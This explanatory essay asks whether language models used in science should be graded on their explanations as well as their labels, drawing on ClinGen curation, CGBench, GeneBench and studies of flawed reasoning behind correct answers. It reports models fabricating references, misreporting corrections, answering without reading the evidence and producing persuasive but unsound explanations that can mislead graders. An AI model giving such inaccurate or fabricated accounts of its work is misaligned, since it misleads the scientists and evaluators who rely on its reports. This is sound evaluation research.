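# Should language models in science be graded on their explanations as well as their labels?

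## What does it mean to grade a model's explanation instead of its label?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Scientists use these models to search the literature, read papers and draw conclusions from them. Researchers measure how well the models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In most benchmarks, each answer is a structured label, such as a category, a code, a multiple-choice option, or a yes or no, and a program counts how many of the model's labels match the known ones. Models can also explain in free text why an answer is right, but in most benchmarks only the label is graded. Some researchers think the explanations should count too, and should be graded against ones written by experts. Clinical genetics, the branch of medicine that links differences in DNA to disease, is a good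 field for examining this idea because its experts routinely write down both a label and a reason.

Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of dietary protein. It usually results from faults in the PAH gene, which encodes the enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine. In 2022, an expert panel published its verdict on one small change in that gene, which swaps a single building block of the enzyme for another. Part of the evidence was a 1998 paper by Okano and colleagues, who had produced the altered enzyme in cultured cells and measured how well it worked. The panel's curator, the specialist who reads the literature and records what it shows, gave this evidence the code PS3_Supporting. ClinGen's *NM_000277.3(PAH):c.208T>C (p.Ser70Pro)* (2022) gives the reason beside the code: the altered enzyme had on average 20% of normal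 activity.

### ClinGen and its evidence codes

ClinGen, the Clinical Genome Resource, is a collaboration begun in 2013 between the US National Institutes of Health, universities and companies. *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* reported that it had over 2,200 contributors in more than 62 countries. Each expert panel covers a gene or a group of diseases and publishes its verdicts in an open database.

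The codes come from a 2015 guideline by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. According to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, the guideline has 28 criteria and rules for combining them to assign a variant to one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign, or benign. The PAH variant met five criteria, which placed it in the likely pathogenic class.

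Each code gives the direction, strength and type of a piece of evidence. In PS3, the P means the evidence points towards disease, the S means it is strong, and the 3 identifies its type, here a laboratory test of what the gene's product does. BS3 means strong evidence, from the same kind of test, that the variant is benign. The number does not indicate how much weight the evidence has. A suffix overrides the built-in strength, so PS3_Supporting means evidence of the PS3 type that the curator counts at the lowest level.

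In *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) tie the strength of a laboratory result to how well the test has performed on variants whose effect is already known, so a curator would mark down a result from a poorly validated test. If there is no rigorous statistical analysis, they ask for at least 11 such variants as controls before a result can count as moderate evidence. They also warn that a normal result may only mean that the test missed the function that matters. Individual panels then set their own thresholds. In the second version of the PAH rules, which came after the 2022 verdict, ClinGen allows PS3_Supporting when activity is at or below 50% of normal and BS3_Supporting when it is above 85%, so a result of 70% qualifies for neither.

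The written reasons contain information that the codes leave out. The PAH record lists another code, PM5, as not met. PM5 applies when a different change at the same position is already known to cause disease, and the curator withheld it because the neighbouring change was only *likely* pathogenic. The later rules permit PM5 at supporting strength in that situation, so the label needs another look, which a reader can tell from the reason but not from the words "not met". ClinGen's *NM_000546.5(TP53):c.877G>T (p.Gly293Trp)* (2025), on a variant in a gene linked to inherited cancer risk, also lists PM5 as not met, but the curator's note explains that the panel had not evaluated the code. Relying on expert text has limits, though, because eight of the 13 unmet codes in that record have no specific reason attached.

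The codes are also about to change. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had laboratories try out a points-based successor on 30 variants. The successor is expected in late 2026 and will rename the codes, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *ACMG AMP Variant Classification Standards Cheat Sheet*. A description of the evidence, such as "twenty per cent of normal activity", will mean the same under either system.

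### Giving a model the curator's job

*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) is a benchmark built from these records. In each of its three tasks, the model must give a structured label and an explanation.

| Task | What the model receives | Label | Explanation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence scoring | Variant, disease, mode of inheritance, paper, the panel's full list of codes | An evidence code | Why the paper earns that code | 239 |
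| Evidence verification | Variant, disease, mode of inheritance, paper, one code and its definition | "Met" or "not met" | Why the paper does or does not satisfy the code | 286 |
| Evidence extraction | Gene, disease, mode of inheritance, paper, ClinGen's categories and scoring ranges | One or more of 13 categories of experiment, each with a strength score | What the experiment found, and why the score departs from the default | 2,155 |

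The examples add up to 2,680, which is also the number of curators' explanations in the benchmark.

Grading the label is simple. In evidence scoring, a program compares the model's code with the curator's and can check each level separately. A model that answers PS1 where the curator wrote PS3 has the direction and built-in strength right but the type of evidence wrong.

Queen and colleagues grade a model's explanation by comparing it with a curator's, which serves as the reference. The two match if they refer to the same piece of evidence and give the same conclusion from it, even if they differ in wording, length or level of detail. A second language model (the judge model) decides whether each pair matches, and the match rate is the share of pairs that do. They applied this check only to evidence-scoring answers whose label (the code) was already correct.

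The 1998 enzyme paper illustrates what grading the explanation adds. Suppose one model answers PS3_Supporting because the altered enzyme kept a fifth of its activity. Its label and explanation are both correct. A second model gives the same code because people with the variant had raised phenylalanine in their blood. That may be true, but it is evidence about patients, which belongs under a different code, PP4, so the model's label is correct and its explanation is wrong. A third model reports the 20% figure accurately but picks the wrong code because it misapplied the coding rules. Grading only the labels would pass the first two models and fail the third, even though the third understood the experiment.

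### From crowd workers to curators

Earlier collections of human explanations were not written by experts. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which added explanations to a well-known set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid crowd workers could explain the answers because the task needs only ordinary reading. For example, a worker could explain that "a man is asleep on a bench" contradicts "the man is playing football" because nobody plays football while asleep. Camburu's team tried scoring the model's explanations by how much their wording overlapped with the human ones, but found the measure unreliable and read a hundred of the model's explanations by hand instead.

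In specialist fields, explanations have to be written by specialists, who are scarcer and cost more. LitGen, a 2019 system by Allen Nie, James Zou and others, was an early use of ClinGen's material. It sorted papers by the type of evidence they contained, and curators' explanations helped train it but were not used to grade it. In 2024 Yunsoo Kim and colleagues published MedExQA, a set of medical questions with more than one explanation for each answer. Even so, Queen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few datasets had explanations to serve as ground truth. Their own source is unusual because curators wrote the texts to justify real classifications to other geneticists, not to test a language model. The texts are therefore authentic, but also terse, since other geneticists can fill in the gaps.

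### A weak and a strong proposal

The debate centres on a one-sentence proposal near the end of the CGBench paper. Queen and colleagues hope that the expert explanations will prompt others to evaluate models in science "on free-text explanations rather than solely on structured classification frameworks". The word "solely" makes this the weak version of the proposal, in which evaluators keep the label score and add an explanation score.

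A strong version of the idea gives explanations priority over labels, or grades explanations alone. *Explanation as Evaluation*, by Groth, Cochez and colleagues, defines an AI system's performance as the combined quality of its explanations. The definition is meant for cases where the right answer is missing, disputed or still in the future, such as the outcome of a legal appeal or a clinical trial. Nobody can score labels in such cases, but a reader can still judge whether an argument is sound, coherent, clear and persuasive.

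Their own small test shows where this could go wrong. They told language models to write clear and persuasive but unsound and incoherent text about an experimental dementia drug, then had other models grade it from 1 to 5. One grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the text 1 for soundness. When told to judge as a lay reader, the same model gave it 3 for soundness and 4 for persuasiveness. Another grading model was not misled under either instruction. The test covered only one clinical trial, used texts written for the purpose, and did not compare explanation quality with prediction accuracy, so it cannot support the definition it illustrates.

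To support the weak version, it is enough to show that explanation scores reveal something the labels do not, and that this is useful enough to justify the effort of grading them. The strong version also needs evidence that good explanations accompany right answers reliably enough for a grader to infer from a good explanation that the answer is right. The main reason for wanting the strong version is also weaker in clinical genetics, because ClinGen's panels have already supplied thousands of labels.

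### Four things "a good explanation" can mean

Both versions depend on what "good" means, which can be at least four things here. An explanation is *correct* if its claims are true and support its conclusion. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. It *agrees with experts* if it relies on what they would rely on. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mostly tested plausibility and faithfulness, and that specialists also need agreement with experts, which the paper calls expert alignment.

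Here is an invented explanation, for a variant in one of the genes behind the RASopathies, a family of developmental disorders:

> In cultured cells, the altered protein signals at the same level as the normal one. The variant therefore does no harm, and BS3 applies.

If the measurement is real and the model based its answer on it, the explanation is faithful. It is also plausible, because most readers, including many biologists, would accept it. But it is not correct, because the conclusion does not follow from the measurement. Variants known to cause these disorders have also looked normal in such tests, depending on the cells and conditions used. For that reason, the panel does not allow BS3 at all (*Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations from the ClinGen RASopathy expert panels*), so the explanation also fails on agreement with experts.

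The same explanation would be unfaithful if the model had never used the measurement, but had instead reproduced the variant's "benign" label from its training data and then generated a plausible reason for it. Even an expert grader could not detect the difference from the text alone.

A correct explanation usually agrees with the curator's, but not always. For another variant of the cancer gene TP53, the ClinGen curator lists three laboratory studies. One found the protein partly functional, one found no loss of function, and one left it unclassified. The panel withheld BS3 because the evidence was conflicting or borderline. A model that reported only the second study would be saying something true but would disagree with the panel, though perhaps it would deserve to lose marks for omitting the other two. In other cases, a paper will support two readings and the curator will have recorded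 only one. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no allowance for valid alternative readings, so they treat a match as agreement with human interpretation, not as proof of correctness.

Agreement with experts can also be strict or loose. A match requires the model's explanation to agree with what one curator wrote about one paper. Expert alignment requires only that the model's claims rest on features that specialists in the field use. In an example from Havaldar and colleagues, a model correctly predicts that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and cites the patient's age of 37, high glucose, low blood pressure and visible distress. Doctors would give weight to the blood pressure but little to the glucose or the distress, and they would worry about age if the patient were over 65.

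### Measuring whether two graders agree

Any score for free text depends on the grader, so the first thing to know about a judge model is how often it sides with a human expert. Suppose that both go through the same 100 pairs of explanations (the numbers are invented):

| | Expert: match | Expert: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: match | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge: no match | 4 | 10 | 14 |
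| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 86 of the 100 pairs, but the judge is much better at identifying matches than mismatches. It labels 76 of the 80 real matches as matches, a true positive rate of 0.95. It catches only 10 of the 20 real mismatches, a true negative rate of 0.50, which means it accepts half of the bad explanations.

Cohen's kappa puts agreement into one number and corrects it for chance. If the two graders handed out their verdicts at random, but in the same proportions as before, they would both say "match" on 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688 of the pairs and both say "no match" on 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028. That makes 0.716 by luck alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most that was available:

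κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. A judge that answered "match" for all 100 pairs without reading them would agree with the expert 80% of the time, with a true positive rate of 1, a true negative rate of 0 and a kappa of 0. High percentages also occur alongside modest kappas in practice. Havaldar and colleagues report that when pairs of human annotators checked the step in T-FIX that scores claims against expert criteria, their ratings put its accuracy at 92%, but the kappa between the annotators was 0.405.

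Errors of this kind directly affect the score a model receives. In the table, the expert finds 80 matches and the judge reports 86, so the model's match rate is six points too high. The judge rejected four good explanations and accepted ten bad ones, but the total shows only the net error of six.

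## What do labels measure well, and what do they miss?

### The case for labels

Checking a structured label takes almost no effort, gives the same result every time, and works the same way for every model. It also requires no judge model, so a judge's mistakes cannot affect the score.

Labels take little work to grade, so researchers can test a model on the same problem several times. This matters because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) tested 60 configurations of language models on 129 problems in biological data analysis, with five or ten attempts at each problem. Python scripts graded all of the answers, which numbered more than 38,000. In CGBench, Queen and colleagues scored the labels of eight models but the explanations of only three, and for each pair of explanations they ran the judge model 20 times and took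 the majority verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) gives another reason to prefer fixed answers, which is that when a model grades against a rubric, the score can vary with the choice of model and the wordiness of the answer.

With enough labels, researchers can also see how a model goes wrong. In CGBench's evidence-verification task, GPT-4o answered "met" for 66% of the examples, and four of the other seven models were also above 60%, but the true share was 43%. The labels alone show that these models accept evidence too readily.

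### Evidence from school exams

Exam designers face the same choice between fixed answers and free text, and have measured the trade-off. Much of the evidence comes from the US Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit. These exams combine multiple-choice questions with essays or worked problems.

An exam is reliable if a second version of it would rank students in much the same order. *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1992) compares question types by how much reliable information they give per hour of testing and per dollar spent. Multiple choice gives more than essays on both measures. One reason is that students can answer dozens of multiple-choice questions in an hour but only a few essay questions, so an essay mark depends more on which topics come up. Essay markers also disagree with each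 other.

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, shows how large the gap can become. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long changes the reliability to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose that an hour of multiple choice has a reliability of 0.90 and an hour of essays 0.60 (both numbers are invented). By the Spearman-Brown formula, students would have to write essays for six hours to reach 0.90, and markers would have six times as much to read.

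Essays might still be worth the money if they measured something that multiple choice did not. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, tested this on the Chemistry and United States History exams. They fitted item response models, which estimate a student's proficiency from the pattern of answers and show how much each question narrows the estimate. The free-text sections added little information beyond the multiple-choice sections. Students could choose some of the free-text questions, and knowing only which ones they chose was almost as informative as knowing how well they answered them.

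*How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) found that multiple-choice and free-response questions mostly measured the same underlying proficiency in Chemistry and Computer Science. The multiple-choice section has supplied 50 to 60% of the marks in the Biology and World History exams, but it would supply 80 or 90% if the weighting were chosen only for reliability.

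This is a serious argument for anyone who just wants to rank models. But it relies on the fact that students who can pick the right answer can usually produce it too. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) cite evidence that the two abilities don't always go together in language models. They also estimate that only about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare answers, while multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The argument about exam time is also weaker for models, since a model can answer as many questions as experts can write.

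The exam studies also provide little information about single answers. A geneticist who relies on a model's answer about one variant needs to know whether that answer is well founded, which a reliable ranking of models does not show.

### What a correct label can hide

In CGBench's evidence-scoring task, each model answered every example five times. Precision is the share of the model's codes that the curator had also given. The best precision was 0.86 for the direction of the evidence (pathogenic or benign), 0.52 when the built-in strength also had to be right, and 0.42 when the exact type of evidence did too. GPT-4o led on the first two measures. o4-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers), led on the third but scored lowest of all eight models on direction alone, so a benchmark with only the coarse label would have ranked it last.

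Queen and colleagues then tested whether the models needed the paper's text. They replaced it with the paper's PubMed ID, its number in a database of biomedical literature, and in another run with the ID of a random paper. The table gives the precision in each case. Random guessing scores 0.524 on direction and 0.038 on the exact type.

| Model | Label | Full paper | Real ID only | Random ID only |
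|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Direction | 0.743 | 0.876 | 0.851 |
| o4-mini | Exact type | 0.420 | 0.238 | 0.196 |
| Llama 4 | Direction | 0.837 | 0.754 | 0.767 |
| Llama 4 | Exact type | 0.361 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | Direction | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4o | Exact type | 0.383 | 0.152 | 0.055 |

o4-mini got the direction right more often without the paper than with it, so a correct "pathogenic" from this model does not show that it used the evidence. Queen and colleagues suggest that the models may have answered from prior knowledge of how geneticists classify the variants. A simpler possibility is that most of the papers point towards disease, in which case a model that always answered "pathogenic" would also score well. The random baseline does not rule this out, because random guesses between two directions are right about half the time whatever the mix of papers. Under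 either explanation, a benchmark that graded only direction would reward o4-mini for ignoring the paper.

The exact type of evidence is a much better test of reading. With a random ID, o4-mini's score fell by about half, so much of it had depended on the paper. But the remaining 0.196 is five times the chance level, which means o4-mini got some codes right without any evidence.

GPT-4o's score for direction, by contrast, barely changed when it had the real ID, but dropped below chance when the ID was random. Knowledge of the variant cannot fully explain this, because the prompt still named the variant. GPT-4o may have linked the real ID to the right paper, or the random ID may have led it to answer about something unrelated. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

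If the models were relying on memory, they should do worse on variants that ClinGen classified after their training data ended. Queen and colleagues compared classifications published before and after November 2024, the latest cutoff among the models. Precision on the exact type fell from 0.431 to 0.280 for o4-mini and from 0.393 to 0.267 for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of memorization because, judging from the error margins, only about 15 examples came after the cutoff. But the share of the curators' codes that o4-mini found rose from 0.487 before the cutoff to 0.600 after it.

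An explanation gives a grader something to check in such cases. A model that has not seen the paper must either admit that or make up a finding, and anyone with the paper can catch an invented result. A model that has the paper can still give an unsound explanation, as Queen and colleagues found when they read the explanations that came with correct codes.

### Building better labels

Someone who favours labels can accept all of this and reply that CGBench's coarse label was a bad one. Its finer label already did better. A benchmark could also require the type of measurement and its value along with the code. In the phenylketonuria example, the model that chose PS3_Supporting because of phenylalanine in patients' blood would then give the wrong type of measurement, and a program could fail it without reading any prose. The model that reported 20% activity but misapplied the coding rules would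 get credit for the 20%.

In CGBench's evidence-extraction task, Queen and colleagues check whether the model raises, lowers or keeps an experiment's default strength score as the curator did. The best model, again o4-mini, agreed with the curator 44.5% of the time, against 15.8% for random guessing. A lowered score records that the curator found the experiment weaker than usual, but not why.

*BixBench3* (2026) applies the same idea to whole studies. An AI agent (a model that can run software and work through many steps) receives the raw data behind a published study and has to reproduce its results. The test covers 138 results from 20 studies. Of these, 56 come directly from the raw data, 44 are two steps away and 38 are three or more, so the scores can show roughly where an analysis went wrong.

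Balepur and colleagues recommend scoring rules that educators already use, such as deducting marks for wrong answers while letting the model abstain, or asking it how confident it is in each option. A model that guesses well from superficial clues would gain less under these rules.

The most ambitious version of the reply is to design the task so that only sound reasoning leads to the right answer. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) does this for 103 problems in genetics and quantitative biology. In one problem, the agent receives records for 520 people invited to a study and data on 60 genetic variants. It has to find the variant most strongly linked to LDL cholesterol and estimate both the variant's effect and the average cholesterol level among everyone invited, as they would be without treatment.

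The data contain three traps. Some people take statins, which lower their cholesterol readings. Only some of those invited came to the clinic, and people with high cholesterol were more likely to come. Two of the variants have faulty data. A careful analyst would use a subset of 100 people with known untreated levels to correct for the statins, reweight the attendees to represent everyone invited, and remove the faulty variants. This analysis gives variant 42, an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy, and an average of 123.09 mg/dL.

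Li and Ho could test these answers because they had simulated the data. They ran the analysis with plausible mistakes and confirmed that the results clearly differed from the right ones. They also made sure that small, reasonable differences, such as a slightly stricter cutoff for bad data, would not change the grade. So more than one method can pass, and the checks guard against the wrong methods that the designers thought of or saw in trial runs. That is still far more protection than an ordinary multiple-choice question offers. A model is very unlikely to get all three numbers right by luck or by remembering a published result.

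Even so, a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how much a model got right or why it failed. Problems in GeneBench have between three and 13 points at which a wrong choice changes the rest of the analysis. Li and Ho acknowledge that a run with six of seven choices right gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. To find out why models failed, they read the models' accounts of their work. In one problem, GPT-5.4 detected that a variant's effect had the wrong sign and corrected it for the calculation, then reported the uncorrected direction in its answer. Li and Ho often found that models detected a problem but did not carry the correction through. They suggest that later versions of GeneBench might score individual stages or use rubrics.

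GeneBench-Pro, the harder successor from June 2026, kept pass-or-fail grading. The best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 28.7% of attempts, or 31.5% in its Pro version. According to the example prompt, the model's grade will depend on "the quality of analytical reasoning" as well as the numbers, and the model should give a short account of its method. Li and Ho collected these accounts for analysis, but the grading scripts did not use them.

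### Where better labels run out

It is hard to be sure that a problem has only one defensible answer, even with simulated data. Li and Ho withdrew three of the original GeneBench problems because of fatal flaws, and for GeneBench-Pro they sent 82 of the 129 problems to outside experts. In a problem about ancestry, a reviewer pointed out a reasonable method that the grader would have failed, so Li and Ho widened the accepted answers. In another, the reference answer came from a faulty version of a standard method, so a model that did the analysis properly could have been marked wrong. Fixed answers therefore also need expert judgement, but the experts supply it once, when they design the problem, and every model is then graded against the same standard.

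Analyses of real data often have no single correct answer. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tasks, notes that conclusions in biology often depend on choices made throughout an analysis. Its designers therefore tried to bring the tasks closer to software engineering, which makes grading easier but leaves out much of the interpretation. They still mark some tasks as not verifiable, including a comparison of mouse models of Alzheimer's disease.

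Other tasks require a judgement that a short answer can't express. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that comparing a final answer with a single reference is not enough for many tasks in the life sciences. In one of their 750 tasks, a model receives data from a cervical tumour and has to recommend one or two targeted therapies. It earns part of the credit for suggesting a particular drug while acknowledging that the drug is not yet an established treatment for this cancer.

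A label could record the name of the drug and even include a box for "not yet standard treatment", but the box would be a hint about which caveat to consider. Finer labels generally have this problem, because each new field is also a hint. The TP53 record with three conflicting laboratory studies is an example from clinical genetics. A field for conflicts between studies would prompt the model to look for one, when the test is meant to measure whether it looks unprompted.

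Finer labels work best when the designers can list the relevant considerations in advance and ask about them without giving the answer away. They can do both for the measured activity of an enzyme, but often can do neither when the question is whether a curator was right to distrust an unusual experiment.

### Justifications that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the justification itself. It accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. The program doesn't need a reference proof for comparison, so the proof can be long and take an entirely new approach. This check is as repeatable as grading a label, and it also rejects a correct answer reached by luck through a bad argument.

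In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. They produced a proof in Lean, which confirmed that the argument was correct. Paul Erdős had worded the problem loosely, and Lean could not determine which version he meant, so mathematicians had to work that out. The mathematician Nat Sothanaphan also translated the formal proof into ordinary mathematical writing so that others could follow it.

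A program could also check part of a curator's reasoning. It can confirm that the altered PAH enzyme's 20% activity meets the panel's threshold for PS3_Supporting, but not that Okano's team measured the activity well or that cultured cells were a reasonable substitute for a patient's liver.

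## How often does a right label come with a faulty explanation?

Experts have to check the explanations behind correct answers one by one, so only a few studies have counted the faulty ones, and most of those studies are small. Two studies of older models found faults in a third to a half of these explanations. The rates for newer models are much lower, although the studies also differ in what they count as a fault.

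### Two counts from older models

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. They used 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, who had the journal's own explanations, graded each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

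GPT-4V chose the right option for 81.6% of the questions, compared with 77.8% for the physicians, who answered without looking anything up. But 35.5% of the model's right answers (about 60 of 169) came with a flawed explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%, and some answers had more than one kind of flaw. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

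A model can misread an image and still answer correctly because the text of the question often contains enough information. On Japan's radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 answered 72% of the questions correctly with the images and 67% without them, according to *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*. In one example from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), most models still gave a diagnosis after the testers removed the image.

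The 35.5% depends heavily on who did the grading, since Jin's team had only one physician grade each question. A second physician also graded 34 internal-medicine questions, and the kappa between the two was 0.47 for the image descriptions, 0.56 for the knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning. Agreement was therefore weakest on the image descriptions, where the physicians had found the most flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who had answered more questions correctly also found flaws in more of the explanations (a rank correlation of 0.92). Nine specialties are not many, and they differ in other ways, but if better doctors do find more flaws, 35.5% is probably an underestimate.

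Another study of GPT-4V used an easier test and got a more favorable result. In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed a doctor, a nurse and a medical student the model's explanation beside an expert's, without telling them which was which. When GPT-4V had answered correctly, the graders preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and the model's 15 times, and had no preference 61 times. When it had answered wrongly, they preferred the expert's 47 times and never the model's. Preference reflects plausibility more than correctness, and someone comparing two texts may not be looking for errors in either. The graders also found that 15 of the 95 explanations for correct answers did not interpret the image well enough to support the choice.

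Faulty explanations were more common in a study of mathematics. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 olympiad problems from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. Graduate students with competition experience checked every step. The models gave the right answer to 117 problems (80.1%), but only 49.6% of those answers had sound reasoning behind them. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound argument. The students' list of faults included generalising from a few examples and assuming the thing to be proved. Both can lead to a correct number, because a pattern that holds in small cases often holds in general.

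### Counts from newer models

Mathematics has changed the most since then. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the six problems of the 2026 IMO. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and zero if it left any essential step unproved. Claude Fable 5 completed all six. Other models audited the proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. In the official competition, IMO graders gave a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models 30 points out of 42, above the gold-medal cutoff of 29 (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). Four of its proofs earned full marks, and the other two earned a total of two points.

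These results show that the best models can now write sound arguments at a level where Guo's team found none. A proof has no label separate from its argument, so the results don't measure how often a model argues soundly when the question only asks for a number.

Physics has a count of exactly that kind. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with fixed answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to every question in numbered steps. Physicists and language models looked separately for the first false step, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these by the part the error played:

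| Kind of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a number or formula, but too small to affect the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

Only about 1% of the right answers lacked a valid argument. One of the two questions asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is added. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

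The count may be somewhat low. The people and models who looked for errors could see the reference answer, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with the right answer. In about a fifth of cases, the physicists and the models also disagreed about whether a solution contained any error.

Newer studies in medicine, mostly of models from 2025, have similar findings. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 usually reasoned well when it correctly answered questions from a postgraduate orthopaedic exam. However, it fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, and did so for both right and wrong answers. Image reading has also improved. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision had made many elementary errors on that exam, whereas radiologists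 gave Gemini 3 Pro's image findings few poor ratings.

In biology, *PertReason* (2026) tested a small model trained specifically to predict how disturbing one gene affects another and to name the chain of regulatory links between them. A program compared each chain with a reference chain. About 21,700 of the trained model's predictions were right, and the program marked the chain wrong in only 339 of those (1.6%). The program was lenient, though, and accepted any connected chain that contained at least half of the reference links.

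There seems to be no comparable count for chemistry. *ScienceArena* (2026) had experts mark answers to science olympiad questions. It describes individual chemistry cases, such as responses that named the right family of reactions but got no credit because the final structure was wrong.

### Explaining a specific code

A genetics curator has to justify a specific code, which is harder than justifying a diagnosis. The nearest evidence comes from hospital medicine. In *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026), language models read hospital admission notes, ranked the possible diagnoses and predicted ICD codes, the standard codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. Two clinicians rated explanations that Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, wrote for 42 of the admissions. They counted an explanation as valid only if the notes supported its facts and the facts supported the diagnosis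 or code.

About 92% of the explanations for diagnoses were valid, but only 67% of the explanations for codes supported the specific code. In the phenylketonuria example, the blood result likewise supported the disease but not PS3. The 67% is rough because agreement between the clinicians on the coding explanations was low (kappa = 0.39).

The clinicians rated explanations whether or not the label was right, so these counts include faults in explanations of wrong labels. But the study also tested indirectly how well a right label predicts a good explanation. Frick and colleagues had a program accept a model's output if its diagnoses or codes agreed closely enough with a reference, and otherwise reject it. The clinicians, who did not know which outputs the program had accepted, rated the explanations in the two groups about equally. With 22 accepted and 20 rejected explanations at the coding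 stage, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that filtering a model's output by its labels is a poor way to collect good explanations.

### What should count as a flaw?

The four counts of faults behind right answers used very different standards:

| Study | Model | Right answers | With a flaw | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | 169 | 35.5% | An error in the image description, knowledge or reasoning |
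| Guo and colleagues | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | 117 | 50.4% | Any step that did not follow, including gaps in the argument |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154 | 15.6% | Any false statement, but not a missing proof |
| *PertReason* | Small specialised model | 21,732 | 1.6% | No connected chain, or under half of the reference links |

Guo's team rejected any solution with a gap, while Yeadon's team accepted plausible claims without proof. Some of the solutions Guo's graduate students rejected would have passed in the physics study, so the fall from 50% to 16% overstates how much the models improved. The two studies also used different subjects and problems.

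A rule that fails the whole solution for one bad step also penalizes long solutions. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step independently has a 98% chance of being sound. A solution with n steps then has a 0.98ⁿ chance of having no faults, which is 82% for ten steps but only 45% for 40. A model that shows more of its working would score lower under this rule, even if it reasoned just as well.

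Jin's guidelines reserve "incorrect" for reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, so reasoning behind a right answer should get "partially correct" at worst, whether it skipped a small step or had a serious gap. We therefore can't tell from the 35.5% figure how many of the flaws were serious.

Other graders have tried to separate serious errors from minor ones. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) compares descriptions of molecules using a rubric that gives more weight to errors in the molecule's identity or structure than to minor imprecision, and does not count a missing detail as an error. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several language models label each defect in a reasoning trace as neutral, minor, major or fatal. In one example, a solution falsely claimed that certain roots were all smaller than 1 in absolute value, and the defect was fatal because the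 rest of the argument depended on that claim. Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had found the right steps, but not whether the severity labels were accurate in general.

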